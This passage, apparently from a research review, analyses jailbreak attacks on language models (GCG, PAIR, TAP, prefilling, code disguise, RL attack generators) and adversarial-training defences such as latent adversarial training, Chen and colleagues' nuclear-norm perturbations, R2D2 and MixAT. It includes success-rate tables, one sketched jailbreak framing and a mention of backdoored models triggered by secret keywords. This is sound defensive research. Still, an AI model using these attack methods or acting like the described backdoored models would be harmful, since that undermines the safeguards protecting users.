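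On 200 HarmBench requests, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The proportional gain was much larger for a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with a fixed target and 23% with the new objective. Geisler and colleagues then replaced the affirmative opening with harmful answers from their successful attacks on the undefended model. The success rate was 50% on the requests for which they had such an answer. A developer who tested this defence only with a fixed target would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

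Higher success rates alone don't show that the search found different answers, since it could have become better at finding the same ones. In one attack that Geisler and colleagues traced step by step, however, the search did move to a different answer. The affirmative opening became more likely at first, then less likely once the model's main answer had turned harmful. In other cases the model refused in its opening sentences and then supplied the content anyway, which a search for "Sure, here is" has little chance of finding. A fixed target therefore leaves some harmful answers unexplored.

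These are individual examples, and Geisler and colleagues did not measure how varied the answers were. Their objective allows any kind of harmful answer, but it is an average reward with no credit for variety, so a prompt that always draws out the same harmful answer can score perfectly.

### Three measures of variety

The most common measure is pairwise embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two texts a and b is

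$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)}{\lVert\phi(a)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(b)\rVert}$$

where φ(a) is the list for text a. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers average it over all pairs, and a lower average means more variety. But the average conceals how the texts are grouped. Take 100 prompts in two groups of 50, with identical prompts inside each group and a similarity of 0 between groups. Their average similarity is about 0.49. A hundred different prompts, each with a similarity of 0.49 to every other, would get the same score.

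Superficial changes can also improve the diversity score. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues found that generators could easily seem more diverse by adding arbitrary text to their attacks, and introduced a length penalty to discourage this.

Counting distinct clusters avoids the problem with averages. Either a program groups similar texts and counts the groups, or researchers define a grid of categories in advance and count the cells that contain at least one text. The count doesn't reflect how evenly the texts are spread, so a generator that writes one prompt 993 times and seven others once each gets the same count as one that writes all eight equally often.

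Semantic entropy takes both the number of groups and their sizes into account. Chen and colleagues adapted it from research on language models' uncertainty. They sort the answers to one request into M groups by meaning. If q_m is the share of the answers that fall into group m, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m \log q_m$$

The table applies the formula, with natural logarithms, to 64 answers to one request.

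| How the 64 answers divide | Distinct meanings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 in each of two groups | 2 | 0.69 |
| 8 in each of eight groups | 8 | 2.08 |
| 57 in one group and one in each of seven others | 8 | 0.56 |

The last set has as many meanings as the middle one, but nearly all its answers mean the same thing, so its entropy is lower than even the first set's. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of meanings, which is 2, 8 and about 1.7 for the three rows. Chen and colleagues calculate the entropy separately for each request and then average the results. If they pooled the answers to different requests, a change of topic would count as a change in the kind of answer.

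Semantic entropy does not measure harmfulness. An attack that produces a refusal, gibberish and a soup recipe is counted as producing three different meanings, even though none of the responses is harmful. The score is therefore informative only alongside a success rate, or when researchers remove the failed attacks first.

### Measurements of attack prompts

Perez, Huang and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2022 with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They trained an attack generator by reinforcement learning, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Later researchers found that generators trained this way end up producing a narrow range of attacks.

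Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained generators to write prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods and the smaller GPT-2-xl produce toxic text. The reward included a term for how far apart the prompts in a training batch were. Without this term, 61 of 100 prompts sampled in the GPT-3 experiment were identical. The generator in the GPT-2-xl experiment ended up writing little except the words "would" and "you", and none of its prompts produced toxic text. The formulas explain why a generator converges on the best attack, but this one converged on a useless attack, so training can also fail before it finds one that works. Even with the diversity term, many of the prompts for GPT-3 were variations on Republicans accusing Democrats of something.

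Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off between attack success and variety. They attacked GPT-4 Turbo with generators about the size of GPT-3.5 and counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the answer. Diversity in the table is based on cosine similarity, and higher values mean more varied prompts.

| Attack generator | Prompt diversity | Success rate |
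|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, one example attack in its instructions | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for harmfulness only, as in the work of Perez and colleagues | 0.02 | 96% |
| Extra reward for differing from earlier attacks ("curiosity") | 0.08 | 69% |
| Reward for meeting an assigned goal and staying close to an example | 0.11 | 89% |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from its own previous attempts | 0.15 | 86% |

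The bottom two rows show Beutel and colleagues' own methods. A language model first wrote a large set of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no test for the answer, and the generator then had to write an attack for each goal. In the last row's version, the generator made several attempts in succession and received a higher reward for a prompt unlike its earlier ones. This version recovered over half the diversity of the untrained generator and kept most of the success rate.

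The curiosity method scored 0.08 on diversity, compared with 0.02 for the plain reward, but Beutel and colleagues read its attacks and found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". The difference in scores may therefore not matter to a defender. The curiosity method was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points in its success rate across three training runs.

Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of similarity scores, that two attacks can have distant embeddings and still use the same strategy. They use a grid of 14 risk categories, such as violent crime or privacy, and 11 attack styles, such as role-play or slang. Their method, QDRT, trains four generators, gives each a share of the styles and rewards an attack only to the extent that it matches its assigned cell. The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method filled against three models.

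| Attack generator | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| REINFORCE with a penalty for leaving the reference model | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

As the theory predicts, the reward maximiser filled the fewest cells and the GFlowNet filled more. But the maximiser fell only 2 to 11 percentage points from its starting level, much less than the collapse in Beutel and colleagues' experiment. The penalty probably helped. The measure is also less sensitive to narrowing, because a single prompt fills a cell even if the generator rarely writes another like it.

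Wider coverage did not make the attacks much weaker. Dividing the total harmfulness score on Llama-3.1-8B by the number of filled cells gives about 0.72 for REINFORCE, 0.70 for the GFlowNet and 0.69 for QDRT. However, Wang and colleagues trained QDRT on the same grid they used to grade it, so its near-complete coverage is partly a result of that training. QDRT still had the highest combined score for coverage and harmfulness when a model not used in training relabelled the attack styles. This rules out a quirk of the original judge, but the second model used the same list of styles, so the result may still depend on that list.

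A simpler remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the generator's training data. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 write attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned Gemma to prefer the successful ones. They counted distinct topics in samples of up to 1,000 successful prompts for each of 14 safety policies. Fine-tuning alone raised the average success rate from 21% to 56% but lowered the average number of topics from 196 to 182. They then cut 5,000 examples per policy to 2,000 by repeatedly deleting one of the two most similar examples. A generator trained on this reduced set covered 346 topics and still succeeded 52.5% of the time.

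The fall from 196 to 182 probably understates how much plain fine-tuning reduced the variety of topics. When a policy had fewer than 1,000 successes, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues counted topics among the successes available, which lowers the score of a weak generator. The generator was weak before fine-tuning, reaching a 10% success rate on only nine of the 14 policies.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski et al., 2026) tested whether a generator could write attacks for goals absent from its training, such as leaking data through web links. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a small generator, Qwen3-8B, from 34% to 85% on the training goals, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. Its successful prompts were slightly less varied after training. Across the trained generators, however, the more successful ones tended to write more varied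 attacks, the opposite of the usual trade-off between success and variety.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for variety. In one configuration, success fell slightly on the training goals but rose on the new ones, and the prompts became more varied than they had been before reinforcement learning. In the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training broke down and the generator rarely succeeded even on the training goals. They could not explain the breakdown, and each result comes from a single run. The reward may also have been poorly suited to encouraging variety, because it compared each new attack with a fixed set written before training. A generator could earn it by repeating one attack that was unlike those in the set.

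### Measurements of attack outputs

All these scores describe only prompts, except Wang and colleagues' grid, which also partly reflects the attacked model's answers. Their judge reads the prompt and answer together before assigning the risk category, which makes up half of the grid. But the categories are topics of harm, so a direct explanation of fraud methods and a play about fraud would fall into the same one.

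Beutel and colleagues also checked whether each answer met the specific goal assigned to the generator. With the plain harmfulness reward, none did. With their single-attempt method, 15% of answers met the goal, but only 3% did with the multi-attempt versions, which wrote more varied prompts. The generators had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier while ignoring the goal. A set of prompts can therefore become more varied while the answers move further from the variety the developers planned.

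Repetitive prompts may also draw out varied answers. Casper and colleagues noticed that GPT-2-xl's toxic completions were more diverse in topic than the prompts that produced them, though they based this on a handful of random examples and did not measure it. Scores for prompt variety may therefore overstate or understate behavioural coverage.

Of these studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues directly measures the variety of attack outputs. It applies several perturbations to the model's activations for the same harmful request and collects the answer under each. An embedding model converts the answers to lists of numbers, which the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups without being told how many groups to find. Semantic entropy then summarises how the answers are spread across the groups. The result depends on how close two answers must be to share a group, and on how researchers treat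 isolated answers, which DBSCAN leaves ungrouped.

Grouping answers by meaning also does not fully fit the argument about blind spots. If the bookshop assistant names the murderer once in English and once in French, the embedding model that Chen and colleagues use may well group the two replies together, because it is multilingual and they mean the same thing. Yet the paper's list of jailbreak behaviours treats multilingual answers as a separate kind. Two flat statements about different suspects could be put in different groups despite having the same form. Human readers could test the measure by sorting a sample of the answers by form and comparing their groups with the program's.

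## Training experiments that vary the harmful answers

Chen and colleagues have come closest to testing carry-over directly, which would mean training copies of one model on different sets of harmful answers. They compare a method designed to draw out varied answers with several older methods, including targeted LAT, which trains on harmful answers written in advance.

### Targeted LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues took some care to vary the requests in their training data. They had the open model Mistral-7B write harmful requests, grouped the requests by similarity and kept one from each group. They did not vary the answers in the same way, and each request came with a single harmful answer. During training, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

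$$-\log P(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x, h+\delta)\; -\; \log\big(1 - P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, h+\delta)\big)$$

where y_ref is the prewritten refusal. Any answer other than that refusal would satisfy the second term. Only the prewritten harmful answer satisfies the first, so it determines where the attack ends up.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, graded by StrongREJECT. The middle column is for ordinary refusal training on the same requests, and the last column adds embedding and latent attacks to that training. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older token search, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying.

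| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The trained model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training on one answer per request gave good protection against prompts that were not in the training data. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and adding the latent attacks reversed that increase.

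Most of these attacks lead to much the same kind of answer, though. GCG searches for a prompt that makes an affirmative opening likely, and prefilling supplies one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT did much worse than targeted LAT against these two attacks, but was comparable or slightly worse against most others. One explanation is that a target helps most when the later attack leads to an answer like the target. Targeted perturbations may also be stronger. One jailbreak the team found by hand was a pupil's question about the history of a homemade weapon, which ended by asking how to make one.

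A separate experiment on backdoors gives better evidence that protection carries over to harmful answers from a different source. A backdoored model behaves well until a secret keyword appears in the prompt, and then it answers harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors from five such models without knowing the keywords. They also had no samples of the backdoored answers, so they trained on harmful text from another dataset. A reward model then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. For one keyword, ordinary preference training raised the score from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding latent adversarial training (LAT) raised it to 2.7. LAT succeeded on all five models. However, the backdoored models were built to comply helpfully, so their answers may have had much the same form as the training text.

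Assogba and colleagues later compared their own defence with targeted LAT. They tested four models with twelve jailbreaks, half wrappers and half re-writers. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores multiplied by 100, and lower scores are better. Usefulness is the average of a knowledge test, an instruction-following test and a rating of fluency.

| Model | Jailbreak score, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
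|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.1 → 8.7 | 74.2 → 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.8 → 0.7 | 84.4 → 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 → 0.2 | 84.2 → 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 → 20.5 | 84.7 → 83.1 |

Llama became almost impossible to jailbreak but lost more than half of its usefulness, while Qwen stayed useful but was still fairly easy to jailbreak. Assogba and colleagues list only one configuration, with one limit on perturbation size, and the same limit can be severe for one model and mild for another. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that data, layers and perturbation size strongly influenced the results. Any comparison with targeted LAT therefore depends on how well the researchers tuned that method.

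### Sixty-four perturbations at once

Chen and colleagues use an attack that does not refer to a prewritten harmful answer or any other particular text. It looks for a set of perturbations that each change the model's later activations a great deal, and in different ways. They chose the layers based on earlier research suggesting that shallow layers mostly represent what a text means, while deeper ones determine how the model behaves.

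1. The program draws 64 random directions in the activations at layer 10. Each is a vector of length 1, and all are perpendicular to one another.
2. It runs the model on eight harmful requests, first unperturbed and then with each direction added at every token position. A number λ sets the strength.
3. It records how far each direction moves the activations at layer 20 and averages this shift over the eight requests.
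4. It adjusts the directions for ten steps to make the 64 average shifts large and different from one another.
5. It trains the model for 20 steps to refuse harmful requests under these perturbations. On harmless requests, again under perturbation, it penalises the model for drifting from its original answers.

The next round begins with new random directions, because the model has changed.

In symbols, let v_k be the k-th direction and h_t(x) the activations at the later layer for request x. The average shift over N requests is

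$$c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_t(x_i;\, \lambda v_k) - h_t(x_i)\big]$$

The averaging favours directions that have the same effect on every request. If a direction produces shifts of length 1 on two requests, their average has length 1 when they agree, 0.71 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposite. A perturbation that makes the model write code for every request therefore scores higher than one with an unrelated effect on each request. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, batches of eight requests gave the best protection. Larger batches made the attacks weaker, probably because few directions work on many different requests at once.

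Measuring the shifts at layer 20 also matters, because perturbations that point in different directions at an early layer can have the same effect at later layers. Making the 64 directions perpendicular at layer 10 would therefore not guarantee anything about the model's behaviour.

Constructing the whole set takes about as long as constructing a single targeted perturbation. Chen and colleagues measured 0.85 seconds for one targeted perturbation and 0.012 seconds for each of theirs, or about 0.8 seconds for all 64. However, the program has to hold about 64 times as many activations in memory during the search.

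### Why the nuclear norm rewards variety

The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the search maximises the nuclear norm of C. This norm is the sum of C's singular values, which measure how far the columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

Take two shifts of length 1. If they are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the nuclear norm is 2. If they are identical, everything lies along one line, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the norm is about 1.41. In general, when the cosine similarity of the two shifts is s,

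$$\lVert C\rVert_* = \sqrt{1+s} + \sqrt{1-s}$$

With 64 shifts of length 1, the norm is 64 if they are all perpendicular and 8 if they are all the same. The more common Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is 8 in both cases, so it does not reward variety.

The penalty for moderate overlap is small. For two shifts of length 1, the norm is 2 when they are perpendicular, 1.93 at a similarity of 0.5, and 1.69 at 0.9. Two identical shifts of length 1.5 score 2.12, more than two perpendicular shifts of length 1, so the search may give up some variety when one direction is especially strong.

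Chen and colleagues give another reason to expect variety. They show that a small gradient step to increase the nuclear norm adds the same amount to every singular value above zero, so the smallest of these grow by the largest proportion. They measure the effect with the effective rank, which is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1 when all the shifts lie along one line and 64 when 64 shifts spread out evenly. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 16/10, or 1.6. Adding 1 to each gives 4 and 2, which raises the effective rank to 36/20, or 1.8.

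This proof applies when the search can change C directly. In practice the search changes the directions at layer 10, and ten layers of the model turn those changes into shifts. The effective rank can therefore fall as well as rise, as happened in the run described below.

### Results against seven attacks

Chen and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and attacked them with requests from HarmBench. Two of the seven attacks are new here. GPTFuzz mutates human-written jailbreak templates, and in the few-shot attack another model writes prompts after seeing a few examples. The code disguise is CodeChameleon, which also encrypts the request. Each cell gives the StrongREJECT scores, multiplied by 100, for the original model, targeted LAT and the new method, in that order. The averages in the last row are calculated from the paper's figures.

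| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 4.5 / 2.2 | 63.3 / 9.7 / 3.2 |
| TAP | 34.3 / 17.7 / 11.6 | 21.2 / 7.8 / 6.3 | 65.5 / 19.3 / 11.2 |
| AutoDAN | 38.8 / 6.9 / 2.2 | 3.0 / 1.1 / 0.1 | 74.7 / 7.4 / 0.3 |
| GPTFuzz | 25.7 / 7.6 / 1.8 | 11.4 / 2.5 / 1.7 | 51.3 / 9.6 / 4.0 |
| Few-shot | 18.3 / 5.8 / 1.7 | 12.2 / 6.8 / 7.5 | 40.6 / 9.1 / 3.2 |
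| Translation | 15.8 / 6.4 / 3.7 | 10.0 / 4.2 / 3.5 | 34.5 / 11.3 / 6.2 |
| Code disguise | 23.3 / 19.9 / 6.3 | 22.3 / 19.2 / 8.3 | 25.9 / 22.8 / 8.9 |
| Average | 29.4 / 10.2 / 4.1 | 15.7 / 6.6 / 4.2 | 50.8 / 12.7 / 5.3 |

The new method also beat the defences ReFAT and Deep-Refusal, which remove refusal directions, and Hu and colleagues' DAT, which varies the prompts. DAT had the best average of the older methods on every model, at 8.7 on Qwen, 6.3 on Llama and 10.9 on Mistral.

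The new method had the lowest score on every attack except the few-shot attack on Llama, where it scored 7.5, compared with 6.8 for targeted LAT and about 6.8 for DAT. That difference is small, and so are several of the differences in the new method's favour on Llama. The results table has no error bars, so it is hard to say which of them would recur in a second training run.

The code disguise and translation results are the most informative for the argument about blind spots. Targeted LAT trains on English answers in plain prose, yet on Qwen it reduced the translation score from 15.8 to 6.4, and the new method improved on this only slightly, to 3.7. On the code disguise, targeted LAT reduced the score only from 23.3 to 19.9, while the new method reduced it to 6.3. None of the other older defences beat targeted LAT by more than a point or two on any of the three models. If the two attacks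 do draw out foreign-language answers and code, refusal carried over well to foreign-language answers but poorly to code.

Chen and colleagues think their method does better on the code disguise because some of its perturbations make the model answer in code during training. The scores fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because StrongREJECT measures how harmful an answer is, not what form it takes. The model may also fail to refuse simply because the prompts are encrypted, and it has to decode a request before it can tell that the request is harmful. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the answers that the code disguise still obtained after targeted LAT were in code.

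This attack also accounts for about 65% of the new method's advantage over targeted LAT in average score on Llama. Without it, the averages are 4.5 for targeted LAT and 3.5 for the new method. On Qwen and Mistral, it accounts for about 30% of the advantage, and the new method is also well ahead on most other attacks on those two models.

### Whether the attacks were adapted to each model

GCG, TAP and AutoDAN search for prompts that work on a particular model, so a demanding test requires running the search again on each trained model. Chen and colleagues generated an answer to every attack prompt but do not say whether they repeated the searches after training or reused prompts found on the original models.

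Reused prompts would make every defence look stronger. A string of tokens that GCG has tuned to one set of parameters may stop working after any substantial training, even if the model remains just as easy to attack with a new string. Since reuse would affect all the defences, their ranking might not change, but a low score such as 1.3 for GCG would be little evidence that a model could resist a determined attacker. Geisler and colleagues' results on circuit breakers show how misleading a weak search can be.

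This doubt applies less to translation and code disguise, because they rewrite requests by a fixed procedure and do not search for a weakness in one model. The large improvement on code disguise is therefore among the more dependable results in the table.

Another concern is how the older methods were tuned. Chen and colleagues gave every defence the same base models and the same type of trainable adapter. For their own method, they also tested a range of settings on Qwen, where they used a perturbation ten times as strong as on the other two models. They do not say how they chose the perturbation size for targeted LAT, whose results varied widely between models in the tests by Assogba and colleagues.

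### The cost in over-refusal

Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Original | Targeted LAT | Best older defence | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

On Qwen and Llama, the new method refused fewer harmless requests than any other defence while also resisting more attacks, so a general rise in refusals cannot explain its advantage over them. On Mistral, it refused more harmless requests than all three defences other than targeted LAT. Compared with the original models, it still roughly doubled the over-refusal rate on Llama and more than tripled it on Mistral.

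The training data included 1,000 harmless borderline requests from OR-Bench. The test requests are different ones from the same collection, so over-refusal could be higher on other sorts of harmless request. Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, with average accuracy on a set of standard tests dropping by 2.6 percentage points on Qwen and 0.8 on the other two models.

### How varied the answers became

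Better protection supports the argument about blind spots only if the new attacks drew out more kinds of harmful answer. Chen and colleagues followed one search through its ten steps and measured the semantic entropy of only the harmful answers, counting an answer as harmful if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.3 out of 1. The last column of the table converts the entropy to an effective number of meanings, assuming natural logarithms.

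| Step | Effective rank of the shifts | Answers that were harmful | Semantic entropy | Effective number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random directions) | 55.4 | 17% | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30% | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 72% | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 70% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67% | 0.70 | 2.0 |

The entropy rose tenfold, from near zero to 0.70, which is about what two equally common meanings would give. It would have been 4.16 if all 64 perturbations had produced harmful answers with different meanings. Only about 43 answers per request counted as harmful at the last step, and 43 different meanings would have given 3.76.

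Some of the increase may also come from having more harmful answers to compare. At the start, only about 11 of the 64 answers to a typical request were harmful, and a request with a single harmful answer automatically has an entropy of zero. From step 2 onwards, the share of harmful answers was roughly stable, and the entropy rose only from 0.60 to 0.70.

Quite different sets of answers can produce an average entropy of 0.70. The answers to some requests might have many meanings and the answers to others just one. Or most answers to a request might share a meaning while a few differ. If 37 of 43 answers share one meaning and the other six each mean something different, the entropy is 0.65. Such a set contains seven meanings, but six of them would appear rarely in training.

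The figures also show that variety inside the model is only loosely tied to variety in what it writes. The random directions had the highest effective rank of the run, yet they produced few harmful answers, and nearly all of those meant the same thing. At the first step, the search made the shifts stronger but less varied, as the nuclear norm allows, and the effective rank fell by more than half. It later recovered to about 42, but the harmful answers had only about two effective meanings.

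Chen and colleagues' sample answers from Qwen also differ in form, which semantic entropy can miss. Asked how to disable the tracker on a rental scooter, Qwen gave steps in Chinese for changing an app's privacy settings under one perturbation, and a comic sketch about someone who pretends to be lost under another. The first perturbation tended to produce Chinese answers to the other requests too, and the second tended to produce theatrical ones. They also identify perturbations that lead to code or direct compliance.

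Some of the samples are useless to an attacker. The sketch about the scooter contains no instructions for disabling anything, and the perturbation that produced Chinese answers sometimes produced refusals in Chinese. Training a model to refuse in such cases may teach it little about real jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues report no entropy for the attacks used in targeted LAT or the other older methods, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. They compare the optimised perturbations with random ones, which few developers would train on. Their measurements therefore do not test the premise that older attacks are narrower, though it is plausible.

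### The ablation

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes. Chen and colleagues did this by training four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, giving each a different share of a set of 512 directions, or none.

| Version | Perturbations | Dissimilar to one another | Aimed at a prewritten answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 0 | – | – |
| Targeted | 1 | – | Yes |
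| Most dissimilar | 64 | Yes | No |
| Full set | 512 | Mixed | No |

Chen and colleagues scored each version with StrongREJECT and also measured how unlikely a refusal became under the 512 perturbations. The version with no perturbations learned its training refusals fastest and most accurately but was by far the easiest to attack. The targeted version resisted better, and the versions with 64 and 512 perturbations did best, with similar results. They call this causal evidence that behavioural coverage, rather than the raw number of directions, makes a model robust.

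The equal results for 64 and 512 directions show that the last 448 were unnecessary. But going from one direction to 64 increases the number of perturbations, makes them differ from one another, and stops aiming them at a prewritten answer. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. Training a version on 64 similar directions would have separated the effect of number from that of variety. If that version had done as badly as the targeted one, variety would be the likely cause. If it had matched the version trained on 64 dissimilar directions, the number of perturbations would be enough to explain the improvement.

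Tests with different settings suggest that this missing comparison matters. When Chen and colleagues varied the size of the set from 16 to 512 directions, protection improved most between 16 and 64 and very little afterwards. They did not select the most dissimilar directions in these runs, although the nuclear norm does favour dissimilar ones. Almost any 64 directions from the full set might therefore have given as much protection as all 512.

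Another set of runs raised the perturbation strength, λ. Up to a λ of 15, the answers became more harmful and more varied, and the trained model became more robust. Beyond that point, semantic entropy kept rising, but the answers became less harmful and the trained model became slightly less robust. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which more varied outputs always help. Very strong perturbations probably make the model incoherent, and incoherent answers raise semantic entropy without resembling what a jailbreak would obtain.

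The refusal measure in the ablation also favours the versions with many perturbations, because it tests them on the same 512 directions their training perturbations came from, whereas the targeted version trained on a direction found in another way. The StrongREJECT scores are a fairer test, and they rank the versions in the same order. The targeted version may also be weaker than the original method, because it used one direction, while Sheshadri and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every request and applied it at four layers.

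Finally, the ablation selected perturbations by how much they differ inside the model, but the trace of the ten-step search suggests that these differences may not correspond to different answers. A more direct test of behavioural coverage would group the perturbations by the kind of answer they produce, such as code, role-play or plain compliance, then train one model on 64 perturbations from a single group and another on 64 drawn from all the groups.

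### What the method leaves out

Chen and colleagues suggest using perturbations that adapt to each request, or that interact with one another, to get beyond straight-line directions in the activations. Adapting to each request would conflict with the current objective, which rewards a perturbation for having the same effect on every request. A search for common effects is unlikely to find harmful answers that suit only some requests. For example, a model can answer a request for a fraudulent message with a finished message, but it cannot answer a request for a route past airport security that way.

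The experiments by Sheshadri et al. and Chen et al. are also limited to models below 10 billion parameters. Larger models can write in more forms and follow more elaborate disguises, which could give attackers more kinds of answer to aim for. But they may also recognise harmful requests more reliably across different forms, which would help refusal carry over. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

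## Training experiments that vary the attack prompts

Most research on adversarial training varies the attack prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues try to vary the harmful answers. The studies that vary prompts either give each request a fixed target completion or train on refusals without harmful answers. They therefore indicate how much protection varying the prompts can give without a deliberate effort to vary the harmful answers.

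### Training on a single attack

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 against GCG alone, with a fixed target string for each attack and the same refusal every time. They reset a random fifth of the attack pool every 50 training steps to keep the attacks varied, but every attack was still a harmful request followed by a string of tokens. The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr-7B, which comes from the same base model but had no adversarial training. PAP rewords a request to make it more persuasive.

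| Attack | Success on Zephyr-7B | Success on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 stopped most GCG attacks but had little effect on TAP. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG and suggested that training may need several different kinds of attack.

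It is unclear what makes an attack unlike GCG, though. A role-play template looks nothing like a string of random tokens, yet R2D2 resisted human-written jailbreaks well. This may be because GCG, AutoDAN and human-written templates all keep the original request and add text around it, whereas in the other four attacks a language model rewrites the request. R2D2's training attacks always contained the request word for word, so the model may have learned to recognise that sort of sentence whatever text surrounds it. PAIR and TAP may also draw out unfamiliar kinds of answer, but the HarmBench classifier records only whether an answer is harmful.

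A later test ranked the attacks differently. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, attacked R2D2 with 40 HarmBench requests. PAIR succeeded on only 7.5% of them and TAP on 15%, while human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 45% and PAP on 65%. On 40 harmful requests from XSTest, another collection, PAIR succeeded on 87.5%. So a model's apparent weak points can vary considerably with the requests and with how researchers run each attack.

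### Paraphrases combined with embedding attacks

Dékány and colleagues' own method, MixAT, trains on two kinds of attack. It uses PAP to paraphrase harmful requests with 40 persuasion strategies, and it uses the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues. Let R(x) be the set of paraphrases of a request x, and let δ be a small shift of the embeddings. There are two ways to combine the attacks:

$$\text{DualAT:}\;\; R(x)\,\cup\,\{x+\delta\} \qquad\qquad \text{MixAT:}\;\; \{x'+\delta \,:\, x'\in R(x)\}$$

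DualAT trains on either a paraphrase or an embedding attack. MixAT starts the embedding attack from the paraphrase, so it reaches points far from the original request. By default, half of MixAT's training batches use paraphrases and half use the plain request. Both methods use fixed harmful answers as targets, so paraphrasing varies only the prompts.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The "at least one" column is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, also counting AutoDAN and the unaltered requests. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

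| Training attacks | PAP | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Human-written | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 90% | 98% |
| Embedding attacks | 30% | 70% | 47.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 82.5% | 48% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 22.5% | 15% | 52.5% | 40% | 70% | 84% |
| DualAT | 10% | 25% | 7.5% | 20% | 0% | 37.5% | 33% |
| MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
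| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% | 15% | 48% |

Training on embedding attacks protected the model against GCG and human-written jailbreaks but not against PAIR or TAP. Training on paraphrases had nearly the opposite effect. Training on both protected against most of the attacks, and adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training mix closed most of the remaining gap. Searching for those strings made training take about eight times as long.

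The model trained on embedding attacks and the one trained on MixAT with GCG answered the same share of harmless requests, so the attacks can't have succeeded on 82.5% of harmful requests for one and 15% for the other just because one model refuses more in general. But both models refused about half of the harmless requests, which is a serious drawback at either level of protection.

The evaluation used 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the attacks involve chance. When Dékány and colleagues ran the attacks three times on a version of Zephyr trained on embedding attacks, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. For MixAT, the figures were 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The gap between MixAT and plain embedding attacks is therefore reliable, but the gap between MixAT and DualAT on Llama could be partly luck.

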